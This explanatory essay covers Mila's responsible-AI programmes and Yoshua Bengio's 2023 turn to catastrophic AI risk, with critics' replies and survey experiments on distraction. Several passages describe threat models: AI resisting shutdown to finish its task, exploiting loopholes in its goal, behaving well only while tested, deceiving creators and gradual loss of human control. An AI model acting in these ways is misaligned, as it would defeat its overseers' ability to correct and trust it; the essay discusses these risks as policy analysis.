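Angelique Mannella and the computer scientist Doina Precup founded the AI4Good Lab in 2017, before the Declaration, to introduce women to machine learning. It later opened to gender-diverse people. The lab had 30 participants in 2019 and 74 in 2025, and the 2025 class built 14 projects. It was still running in 2026, when a group from Edmonton presented four projects at Mila, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Amii marks a decade of AI4Good bootcamp* (2026). One project, a tool that helps food banks prepare for sudden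 demand, won an award for its potential social impact.

Mila's Indigenous programmes have grown since 2024. Indigenous Pathfinders in AI, which Mila started with the education charity Indspire, had 11 participants in its first year and 21 in its second. The second group built eight prototypes on subjects including health, language and food sovereignty. Two former participants went on to work on SAIGE, which matches Indigenous students with scholarships. In summer 2025 more than 170 people came to Mila's first Indigenous AI Gathering.

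A related project, FLAIR, aims to develop a quick way to build speech recognition for Indigenous languages. Commercial systems need large amounts of recorded speech, which many endangered languages don't have. Mila's *La stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle du Canada* (2026) notes that the new national AI strategy presents FLAIR as a model. The strategy also includes investment in Indigenous-led AI programmes.

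### Did the work shrink after 2023?

Mila's annual figures cover the institute as a whole and its summer school over time. The table's number of professors for 2022–23 is the following year's total minus that year's 37 arrivals.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | about 122 | 159 | 197 |
| Research projects | 599 | 734 | 657 |
| Summer school participants | about 40 | 40 | 41 |

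The number of research projects at Mila fell by about 10 per cent in the last year, although it had more professors. The totals cover every subject from robotics to medicine, so they don't show whether fairness research declined. Mila's list of people who explore responsible AI doesn't show this either, because its more than 90 names include Bengio and specialists in many other fields.

AI for Humanity's own portfolio has grown. It had five applied projects in spring 2024, and the website that carries Mila's *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026* listed 11 in late 2026, still including Biasly and Infrared. Some of the increase may be due to classification, since FLAIR already existed in 2024 under a separate heading and Antenna, a platform for identifying insects, began elsewhere in Mila. The list may also include projects that are no longer active. But at least part of the growth was real, since Allia,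 the assistant for families of autistic children, was new in 2025 and SAIGE grew out of the Indigenous programme.

Mila reported 9,677 learners in programmes and conferences on responsible AI in 2024–25. Mila's *Impact Report 2023-2024* has no matching total, but it lists over 5,000 public servants, more than 250 people in responsible AI courses and around 3,900 at science events, or about 9,150 in all. If the later figure covers the same activities, Mila's audience grew by roughly 6 per cent. Comparing the later figure with the 5,000 public servants alone would make Mila's audience appear to have nearly doubled.

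The new programmes Mila started after Bengio, its founder, turned to catastrophic risk are stronger evidence that work on present harms continued to matter to the institute. In February 2024 it held its first international conference on AI and human rights, with more than 200 participants, and Bengio took part in the opening conversation. That year Mila also started the Indigenous Pathfinders programme and a service that puts policymakers in touch with AI scientists. It added the AI Policy Fellowship and the AI for Humanity studio in 2025.

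This comparison is weakest on funding, because the 2024–25 accounts have no line for AI for Humanity and combine "projects, industry relationships and training" in one category. Quebec gave Mila C$21 million over three years in April 2023, according to Mila's *Impact 2022-2023*, but that was for the whole institute. Donors' support for Bengio's safety and policy work is listed separately, at nearly C$2 million. The social-impact work may well have received more than that, or its share of Mila's budget may have fallen while its list of projects grew.

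Benjamin Prud'homme was executive director of AI for Humanity at the time of the first summer school in 2023, according to *Collaboration Mila-UdeM*. By late 2024 he was Mila's vice-president of policy, safety and global affairs. The new position put safety and policy under one manager, but the courses and projects he had overseen continued.

Their purpose shifted somewhat. Mila now sells advice on responsible AI, and its clients have included the city of Vaudreuil-Dorion, which wanted to use chatbots to answer residents' questions. On its website, Mila describes TRAIL as a course for "professionals and leaders" and doesn't mention the version for researchers. If that version has ended, Mila is teaching responsible AI to more outsiders while doing less to influence its own laboratories. The social-impact work as a whole held up and probably grew, but more of the growth came from services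 and training than from identifiable new fairness research.

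## Why did Yoshua Bengio turn to catastrophic risk in 2023?

Bengio, Mila's founder, had worried about misuse of AI for years, and as early as 2017 he doubted that anyone could make an AI system's goals match human values completely. In 2023, while Mila's social-impact work continued, he changed his mind mainly about timing. Because of ChatGPT and his own work on machine reasoning, he came to believe that AI might outperform people at most mental tasks within a few years, possibly before anyone knew how to control it.

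### What did he believe before ChatGPT?

Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023) that the topic had interested him for about a decade. His interest was mild for much of that time. In January 2016 he told Knight, in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), that machines were "still so stupid" and improved only slowly, in specialised ways, from millions of examples. He agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences of AI, but military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses worried him more than computers taking over the world.

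David Krueger, a PhD student in Bengio's laboratory, had raised the subject with him several times. Krueger wrote that Bengio "has moved on this issue" in a comment on V_V's *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016), a post on the forum LessWrong. The Asilomar conference of January 2017 shifted Bengio's views further. He said in *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he had thought less about AI safety before the conference, and he praised a talk by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on controlling advanced AI.

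Bengio signed the conference's principles with reservations. Under one principle, developers should be able to "assure" that the goals of highly autonomous systems would match human values. Bengio thought "assure" was too strong because complete alignment might be impossible. He had also signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, and he told Conn that irresponsible or malicious people were among the greatest dangers.

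In July 2017, the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended US$2.4 million over four years for technical research at Mila on risks from advanced AI, according to its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017). Of this, US$1.6 million was for Bengio and his co-investigators, and the rest was for Joëlle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill. In the forum thread *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive" three years earlier. Another gave Krueger, who ran AI safety meetings at Mila, much of the credit for Bengio's new interest. These are informal recollections, but the grant shows that work on advanced AI's risks had support at Mila almost six years before Bengio's public warnings.

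He still thought the danger was distant. "We are far from human-level AI", he told Ford in *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews. The following year he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, about the danger of AI that pursues the wrong goals. After reading the draft, he still expected AI to do good overall if governments regulated against discrimination and banned lethal autonomous weapons. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explained that he had understood Russell's argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career.

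He also recalled in the essay that in those days it "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some knowledge was dangerous or some code should not be made public. That is odd, because the Montreal Declaration has a clause on withholding dangerous algorithms. Perhaps his co-authors cared more about that clause than he did, or perhaps he later overestimated how much he had changed.

### From ChatGPT to the US Senate

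OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio told TIME that he had a "visceral" reaction to it, but his August 2023 essay describes a more gradual change. He first looked for the chatbot's failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its mistakes. Then GPT-4 showed clear progress in reasoning, although OpenAI had probably changed little in the underlying design and mostly used more computing power and data.

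Bengio's own research gave him another reason for alarm. Language models were weak at slow, deliberate "system 2" thinking, and he had been working for over two years on a way to train large neural networks to do it. If scale alone had produced fluent language, and research like his could supply the reasoning, human-level AI might be close.

Bengio shortened his forecast for human-level AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. He gave the new range 95 per cent confidence in the FAQ and 90 per cent in the essay two months later, a small difference which suggests that the forecast was a rough personal judgement. Researchers can easily overestimate how close their own project is to success, though few people were better placed than Bengio to judge progress in AI.

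In March 2023 Bengio signed the open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. He feared that people would use machines that could pass for human to manipulate public opinion, and that a few individuals, companies or countries would gain too much power. Runaway AI was not his main reason for signing.

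He mentioned AI that causes harm against its programmers' wishes as a longer-term risk. But he distanced himself from much of "long-termism", which gives great moral weight to the far future, and wrote that harm to people alive today was "much more tangible". Mila publicised his position in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, which described the pause as time to make AI more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, all familiar aims in responsible AI.

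Loss of control became Bengio's main subject on 22 May 2023, when he published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He argued that someone might build one on purpose, or that a company or army might create one by accident while competing to build more capable machines.

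Some of his remedies were technical or legal, such as banning autonomy for AI more powerful than GPT-4. He also wanted less poverty and inequality and better mental health care, because misery and injustice can produce the rage that might lead someone to build a rogue AI. Marc-Antoine Dilhac and Catherine Régis, two of his co-authors on the Montreal Declaration, commented on a draft, so he was still talking to his colleagues in philosophy and law, though commenting on a draft is not joint research.

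At the end of May, Bengio also signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk the world should work to reduce. Mannie (2023) noted in June, for Global News, that Bengio and Hinton were talking about AI wiping out humanity only about six months after ChatGPT's release.

On 31 May the BBC ran a web headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He never said that to the BBC or anyone else, as he pointed out in his essay. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for society. He meant that he was reconsidering whether his research, on its current course, still matched his values.

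**The Senate.** After the June FAQ, Bengio took his case to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) he set out three ways for AI to do major harm:

- People could use it as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen.
- A tool could cause damage that nobody intended, as when a lending program is biased against people of colour.
- People could lose control of a system that resists being switched off because it could not then finish its task.

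Bengio asked senators to consider who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match human intentions, how capable it is and how much it can do in the world. An AI system that runs a building's heating can do less damage than an equally capable one that controls weapons. His proposals included licensing access to the most capable systems, registering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and, until there was clear evidence of safety, strictly regulating or banning advanced AI likely to develop its own goals.

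He also wanted a network of laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI, ideally non-profit and independent of governments. In October 2023 he was still arguing for the idea in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), calling for a "humanity defense organization". Nearly two years after proposing the network, he launched a non-profit of his own.

In the August essay Bengio asked why intelligent colleagues with similar values disagreed so strongly about the danger. Part of his answer was that people want to believe their work does good, so they look for reassuring arguments. He wrote about his 20-month-old grandchild and admitted that on some days he wished he could dismiss his thoughts about the danger. But strong emotion can also make people overestimate a danger, as a sceptic could point out, so Bengio's motives don't settle whether he was right. He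 acknowledged that his own thinking was probably still biased.

### How the argument works

The FAQ includes a short poll that turns Bengio's argument into a calculation. Readers estimate four probabilities, assuming that society makes no relevant changes to its rules:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if A is true, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
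- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, so that it pursues harmful goals its makers did not intend.
- **D:** if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately:

*P*<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. Suppose A is 50 per cent, B is 20 per cent, C is 50 per cent and D is 80 per cent. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6 per cent. If researchers solved misalignment completely, C would be zero and the risk would fall to 2 per cent, with the remaining risk coming from malicious people. If C stayed at 50 per cent but defences worked 99 per cent of the time, the risk would be 0.3 per cent. These inputs are invented, and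 Bengio didn't publish his own. The exercise mainly helps two people see exactly where they disagree.

The premise that superhuman AI may come soon rests on the surprising progress of 2022 and 2023 and the billions of dollars companies were spending to continue it. Bengio agreed that fundamental pieces were missing and said he hoped that finding them would take decades. He claimed only that nobody could rule out finding them within a few years.

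Bengio also argued that digital minds have built-in advantages over people, as Hinton had in a talk at Cambridge. Human speech carries about 39 bits a second, while computers can exchange trillions of a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Many copies of a model could study different material and quickly pool the results. A machine with human-level learning would therefore probably surpass people in many tasks, but by how much is unclear. Some knowledge comes only from physical experiments, and faster communication would not speed all of them up.

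Powerful AI might have bad goals, either because someone chose them deliberately or because developers failed to express what they wanted. By 2023 there was already an example of the first. A program called Auto-GPT had turned ChatGPT into an agent that could act on the internet, and the creators of Chaos-GPT had, as a joke, told their agent to destroy humanity.

The accidental route is harder to picture. In his testimony, Bengio compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. No contract covers every circumstance, so a company can follow the wording and still defeat the purpose, and an AI system might do the same with its goal. Almost any task also gives a sufficiently capable agent a reason to stay switched on and gain more influence, because both would help it finish.

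Bengio thought researchers might avoid the danger by building a safe superhuman "oracle", which would answer questions but have no goals of its own. But he said in the FAQ that someone could easily write a program around the oracle that used its answers to pursue a goal, as Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT. A safe design would therefore still need laws or institutions to stop people from misusing it.

The last premise is that even a small chance of an enormous harm justifies precaution, which goes further than the Montreal Declaration's clause on open access. By 2023 Bengio thought people should act even when the probability was low if the possible harm included the deaths of a large part of humanity.

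The premise about goals matters most. If developers could reliably make AI act as intended, and keep it away from people with terrible intentions, its speed and power would mostly be good news. If superhuman AI took fifty years to arrive, the problem would be less urgent but would still need solving. In his essay, Bengio likewise called it a "critically important conclusion" that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had doubted complete alignment since 2017, but until ChatGPT he thought there was plenty of time to work on it, which explains why he spoke out in 2023.

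### What did he say about discrimination and concentrated power?

Bengio opened the FAQ with harms that AI was already causing. He wrote that it was amplifying discrimination and bias, and concentrating expertise, power and capital in the hands of "a small non-representative group of humans". He added that the people in this group were more often white men from the richest countries who had computer science degrees, and that their dominance possibly came at the expense of many others. He referred readers to the Montreal Declaration, Ruha Benjamin's *Race after Technology* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*.

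Bengio described catastrophic outcomes as "part of a spectrum of harms and risks", all of which required investment and oversight to protect human rights and humanity. His use of "catastrophic" included severe damage to democracy and human rights, even if few people died. He answered the charge that such warnings distract from present harms by writing that it was not "an either/or choice" and that the same regulations, audits and tests could help with both.

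He also argued that discrimination and concentrated power are part of the wider technical problem of alignment, because people build AI systems and companies whose goals don't match society's needs. In the testimony, he gave the example of a computer vision system that recognises Black people's faces less accurately, although its makers never intended this.

The connection is real but fairly loose. An auditor can test the vision system on thousands of photographs and measure its error rate for each group. No comparable test can establish that a much more capable system will never resist its operators, since it might behave well only while people are testing it. A single regulator could reasonably oversee both problems, but its staff would need different methods for each. Bengio's spectrum is therefore a better argument for shared institutions than for the shared research programme Mila would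 need to integrate its two kinds of work.

### Is safety an ordinary engineering problem?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the best-known critic of Bengio's and Hinton's warnings. He thought any danger from human-level AI was essentially an engineering problem that people could solve, according to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*. He and Bengio took opposite sides in a 2023 Munk Debate, part of a public debate series in Toronto, on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat.

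Bengio told the Senate that LeCun shared his new estimate that human-level AI was a few years to a couple of decades away. He added that they both thought current systems lacked some aspects of reasoning, whereas Hinton believed researchers probably had the necessary ingredients already. This is Bengio's account of LeCun's position, but it suggests that Bengio and LeCun disagreed mainly about control rather than timing.

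In 2024, after many debates with LeCun, Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He grouped his replies by objection and didn't attribute specific objections to LeCun, but several of the replies are relevant to LeCun's engineering argument.

Engineers, he wrote, design how a deep learning system learns but don't directly design how it behaves, and the result is too complex for them to inspect fully. They then give it a main goal, *G*, and an approximate description of acceptable behaviour, *S*. If *G* is easy to reach within any reasonable reading of *S*, there is no problem. If *G* is difficult, the system has to search harder and is likely to find readings of *S* that respect its wording but defeat its purpose. For example, an AI trading program told to double a fund's profits without breaking the law might behave well in a rising market but hunt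 for legal loopholes in a falling one.

LeCun could reply that engineers have always learned from failure. Early aircraft crashed, and designers made later ones safer. Bengio's answer was that society may not get many attempts against a system cleverer than its best lawyers. This depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. In the FAQ, he most feared a single algorithmic advance that sharply raised AI's intelligence, and he accepted that people would have a chance to adapt if progress was slow enough. If dangerous behaviour first appears in weak systems, where mistakes are survivable, LeCun's view looks much stronger. But if it appears only once AI can hide it or resist correction, trial and error could fail because people might not be able to recover from the first serious mistake.

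Bengio also disputed the argument that companies will build safe AI because customers want it. He said that profit and safety sometimes conflict, and gave fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide as examples. He doubted that well-behaved AIs would protect people by outnumbering rogue ones, because an attacker can have the advantage, for instance by developing a biological weapon in secret and releasing it before anyone has a cure. The same worry made him cautious about open-source AI. He accepted that publishing current models might do more good than harm, partly because academics need them for safety research, but he wanted democratic governments to decide when a model was too dangerous to release.

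Critics have also compared the case for precaution to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite. Such reasoning would justify far too much, since any chance of an infinite loss, however small, would warrant any sacrifice. Bengio answered that the losses need not be infinite and the probability wasn't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5 per cent.

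The figure is high enough that the argument is no longer a version of Pascal's wager, but only if researchers can estimate such risks. Bengio trusted it only "to some extent", as he would economists' long-term forecasts. He agreed that polls alone shouldn't determine policy, but they do make it hard to dismiss the danger as negligible without a strong argument, and he thought his opponents had yet to offer one.

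### "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress"

Bengio and 24 co-authors set out their concerns in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short paper published in *Science* on 20 May 2024 (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). His co-authors included computer scientists such as Russell and the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, as well as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Bengio's former student Krueger, and specialists in law and governance. Only Bengio and Sören Mindermann gave Mila as an affiliation, so the paper is better evidence of Bengio's international network than of collaboration within the institute.

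The paper describes itself as a consensus paper, but the agreement is among people who were already concerned. It doesn't extend across the whole field, since critics like LeCun were not among the authors.

Bengio and his colleagues began with the speed of AI progress. Each year, spending on training the most advanced models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. If these gains multiply, the effective computing power behind the largest models grows about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). Only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. Bengio and his colleagues thought that AI might surpass people in many critical fields within that decade or the next, and that an irreversible loss of control could end in mass death or human extinction.

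They also described a more gradual way people could lose control of AI. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies and armies that check its decisions may fall behind rivals that don't. People could hand over important roles one at a time, without any AI system seizing them.

Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They listed nine areas for research, including honesty, tests for dangerous abilities and ways to understand a model's inner workings. Another was "inclusive AI development", which covers reducing bias and reflecting the values of different populations. They wrote that addressing present harms and preparing for new ones was "not a question of either/or", but fairness was a small part of their programme.

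Bengio and colleagues recommended that governments have regulators with technical expertise, protect whistleblowers and ensure that outside auditors have access from the start of a model's development. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as aviation and medical device companies already do. This would put the burden of proof on developers, so a regulator could restrict a model without first showing that it is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues thought that people with very different forecasts could support the rule, because a developer of a weak model could easily make its case.

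Six years after the Montreal Declaration, Bengio also argued that governments should be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. He accepted voluntary promises only until such laws were in place, and wanted companies to publish them as "if-then" commitments. For example, a company might promise that if tests showed its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would withhold the model until it had specific protections.

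## Does concern about catastrophic risk draw attention from present harms?

Bengio insisted in 2023 that people could address AI's present harms and its catastrophic risks at the same time. Several of his colleagues at Mila thought warnings about extinction would in practice draw regulators, researchers and the public away from problems such as surveillance and disinformation. Experiments suggest these warnings don't distract ordinary news readers from present harms, but there is much less evidence about their effect on research funding. When Canada tried to pass an AI law, people argued mainly about how quickly to pass it and whom to consult, and less about which kind of risk mattered.

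### The objection from inside Mila

In 2023 *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* replied to the one-sentence statement on extinction that Bengio had signed that May. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, all professors at Mila, wrote it with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google. The three professors worked in computer science, neuroscience and mathematics, so the dissent didn't come only from ethicists.

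Richards and colleagues mainly argue that attention is finite. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and academics and funders can't take on every problem. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so a single dramatic danger can dominate public debate. The group concluded that "prioritizing existential risk may impair our ability to mitigate known risks", whereas work on known risks does not hinder efforts to prevent extinction, and they thought it might even help. For example, defences against AI-assisted fraud might also stop a superintelligent system from persuading people to build it a power station.

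This asymmetry depends on their view that people would see a rogue AI coming. They wrote that one species wipes out another by taking its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. An AI system that killed everyone would lose the miners, engineers and electricians who keep it running, unless machines had already taken over the whole supply chain. It would also need weapons that someone had let it control. Each step towards such a world would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

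The checkpoints would help only if someone were willing to stop at one. Bengio and his co-authors later warned in *Science* that competition could lead people to hand over roles gradually. Society could then pass every checkpoint without stopping, because each step would look profitable and none would look final.

Richards and colleagues accepted that AI could cause mass death without being superintelligent, for instance through a mistake in an automated nuclear weapons system. Their objection concerns extinction by a rogue superintelligence, so it doesn't apply to much of what counts as catastrophic risk. They didn't want research on extinction by superintelligence to stop, but they denied that the risk should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. They compared it to an asteroid strike, a real danger on which the world spends relatively little.

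Their most concrete worry was about rules that help with one problem and make the other worse. A ban on openly releasing powerful models might keep them from people who would misuse them, but it could also reduce transparency and strengthen monopolies. For example, a fairness researcher who can download a model can examine it for bias without the company's permission. More money or attention wouldn't remove this conflict.

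Other critics were blunter. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called the March 2023 pause letter "essentially misdirection" in a Motherboard interview quoted by the blog Birchtree. She wanted laws on where and when companies may use language models, and more openness about the data behind them. A *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, also told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

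### What did Bengio and his critics disagree about?

On 14 August 2023, Mila hosted a panel, initiated by Bengio, on the risks of AI. Obvia, IVADO and Mila's *The Major Risks of Generative AI* (2024) contains written answers from Bengio, four other panellists and the moderator. Golnoosh Farnadi, who leads fairness research at Mila, spoke on the panel but wasn't available for the written version, so it lacks the participant best placed to say whether her field and Bengio's had questions in common. The contributors answered separately, so Bengio's answers show where he agreed and disagreed with the others but aren't direct rebuttals.

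Caroline Lequesne, a public law specialist at Université Côte d'Azur in France, came closest to arguing that concern about catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. She accepted that the darkest scenarios were possible, even probable, but said they were not yet proven and could not take up all of a government's political energy. She warned against "the sacrifice of the present in the name of a hypothetical future" while pornographic deepfakes were already harming people.

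Bengio listed three dangers in the order he expected them: deliberate misuse, excessive concentration of power and loss of control. He put existing human rights violations under concentration of power and said more representative decision-makers could reduce them. So he included present harms, though most of his proposals concerned very powerful systems.

Bengio and Lequesne also differed over secrecy. Bengio wanted his proposed defence laboratories to work under multilateral oversight but keep some of their countermeasures classified. Lequesne argued that AI law should not become a law of exceptions and secrecy, and wanted a public forum where citizens could take part alongside the laboratories. Each had a point, since publishing a countermeasure can help attackers get round it, but classifying it prevents citizens from overseeing that work.

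Sonja Solomun, of McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, shared Bengio's concern about concentrated power. Bengio thought competition was a weak protection because only a few companies could afford the most advanced AI. He wanted non-profits to audit them and to build alternatives for the public good. Solomun wanted society to ask first whether an AI system should be used in a given setting, and to ban it in cases such as those where people had to accept surveillance to get housing.

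The sharpest disagreement was with Jocelyn Maclure, a McGill philosopher who then chaired Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology. He saw nothing in recent progress to suggest that an uncontrollable superintelligence was imminent or even likely. He argued that some features of intelligence might depend on a living body that has to survive in its environment, and that a robot body or digital avatar might not be an adequate substitute. Asked the same question, Bengio said that neither neuroscience nor AI gives any reason to think human intelligence is the highest possible. He added that every intelligence has limits, because some problems need more computing power than anyone could have, so he found the idea of a "singularity" implausible.

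Hugo Loiseau, a political scientist at Université de Sherbrooke, was closer to Bengio on policy. He saw the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons as an example for regulating AI, and Bengio wanted international agreements to register the largest models and keep them off the internet. But Loiseau expected powerful states to restrict other countries' AI while building their own, as they do with cyberweapons, which is a reason to doubt that such agreements would hold.

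Like Bengio, the moderator, Juliette Powell, a technology consultant and author, thought the world might need a network of non-profit laboratories. She wanted many of their members to come from outside AI. She also thought computer engineers should have to be certified in responsible AI and answer for the harm their systems cause.

The organisers found broad agreement on the need for international governance and on threats to democracy. The main dispute was over whether loss of control was plausible enough to be a priority, which the organisers attributed partly to different views of what AI can do and what human intelligence is. Better evidence could narrow this factual disagreement. Despite it, Maclure called for binding AI laws as firmly as Bengio did.

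### Do the two problems have the same causes?

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), published in TIME four days before the panel, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan answered the charge that concern about catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. Both had volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it. They argued that discrimination today and a catastrophe later would share some causes.

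Nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. Brauner and Chan describe a program that was supposed to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the program could rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick white patient. A far more capable system that pursued a poor substitute for its intended goal could do much more damage.

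The other cause is competition without enough accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened users. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, which pushed them into poverty. The same pressures could lead companies to deploy much more powerful systems before testing them properly.

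Brauner and Chan proposed four measures:

- democratic oversight of computing power and data;
- independent audits, with standards and agencies to enforce them;
- human control over critical decisions, and no lethal autonomous weapons;
- less spending on making AI cleverer, and more on safety, transparency and research into its social effects.

The last of these is the best answer to the point about finite resources. If the money comes from the budget for building more capable AI, safety researchers and fairness researchers don't have to compete for it. Audits are only a partial answer, since an agency that checked for both kinds of harm would still have to divide its staff between them. Brauner and Chan accepted that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

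Bengio was less diplomatic in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023, where he said that calling existential risk a distraction was "not an honest argument". He compared it to making people choose between cutting carbon emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, when they obviously need both. He also said he had worked with social scientists and philosophers on the ethics of AI for eight years, and that his new concern was a natural continuation of that work.

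The accusation of dishonesty was unfair to colleagues like Richards, who had granted that people who warn of extinction are mostly sincere. They were arguing about what institutions can manage, and they could be right even if everyone wanted to solve both problems. A government that cuts emissions and builds flood defences still has to decide how much to spend on each.

In the same interview, Bengio made the stronger argument that concentrated power lies behind many of the harms critics complain about now. He feared that it could end in an authoritarian world government that uses AI to watch everyone. On concentrated power, the two camps are worried about the same process at different stages, and antitrust law or democratic oversight might slow it.

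### The criticism at NeurIPS 2025

Alex Reisner of The Atlantic made the same charge after hearing Bengio speak in December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences. According to Landymore, in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, Reisner noted that Bengio warned of AI that might deceive its creators and of powerful people who might use it to sway public opinion. But Reisner wrote that Bengio "did not mention how fake videos are already affecting public discourse" and didn't meaningfully address chatbots' effects on mental health. Bengio put the catastrophic harms three to 20 years away.

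A speaker's choice of examples is weak evidence of neglect, because no talk covers everything. The omission of fake videos is stronger evidence, because a warning about AI and public opinion was the obvious place to mention them and Mila's own researchers had built a dataset to detect political deepfakes. Reisner also observed that many AI developers were thinking about the technology's most tangible problems while the public discussed imagined ones. If so, researchers at the conference were less distracted from present harms than the people who listened to its most famous speakers.

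Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, made a different criticism in her NeurIPS keynote, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?* In the abstract, she argued that optimists and pessimists alike treat the arrival of human-level AI or superintelligence as the decisive moment. She thought "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" could cause chaos long before then by making difficult things easy. Societies use difficulty as proof. A carefully written letter used to show that an applicant had made an effort, and a video showed that an event had happened. Once anyone can produce either in seconds, employers and courts need other ways to decide what to believe.

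Tufekci's complaint doesn't depend on attention being limited. She argues that people who measure AI against human intelligence look for the wrong signs, and would do so however many researchers they had. When someone in the audience objected that the field already knew about problems such as chatbot addiction, she answered that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction". Yet nearly 10,000 people came to hear her, according to *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025), from Princeton's AI and Society Lab, so the conference had given present harms one of its largest audiences. She didn't dismiss the other side either, and the lab's *Executive Summary* grants that many of the risks of powerful AI deserve attention.

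### What happens when people read about extinction?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the objection holds among the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All participants lived in the United States, except for half of those in the second experiment, who lived in Britain.

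One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would react to the content rather than the writing style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

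The headlines about existential threats did make people more worried about existential threats. In the first and third experiments, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The changes in those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
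|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

*P* is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 = 3.45).

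Only one of the seven changes is negative. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The one clearly significant change is positive, with people who had read about extinction thinking AI more capable of causing immediate harm. In the third experiment, all groups also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. These results count against the simple version of the distraction argument, in which a frightening story about the future makes people forget the present.

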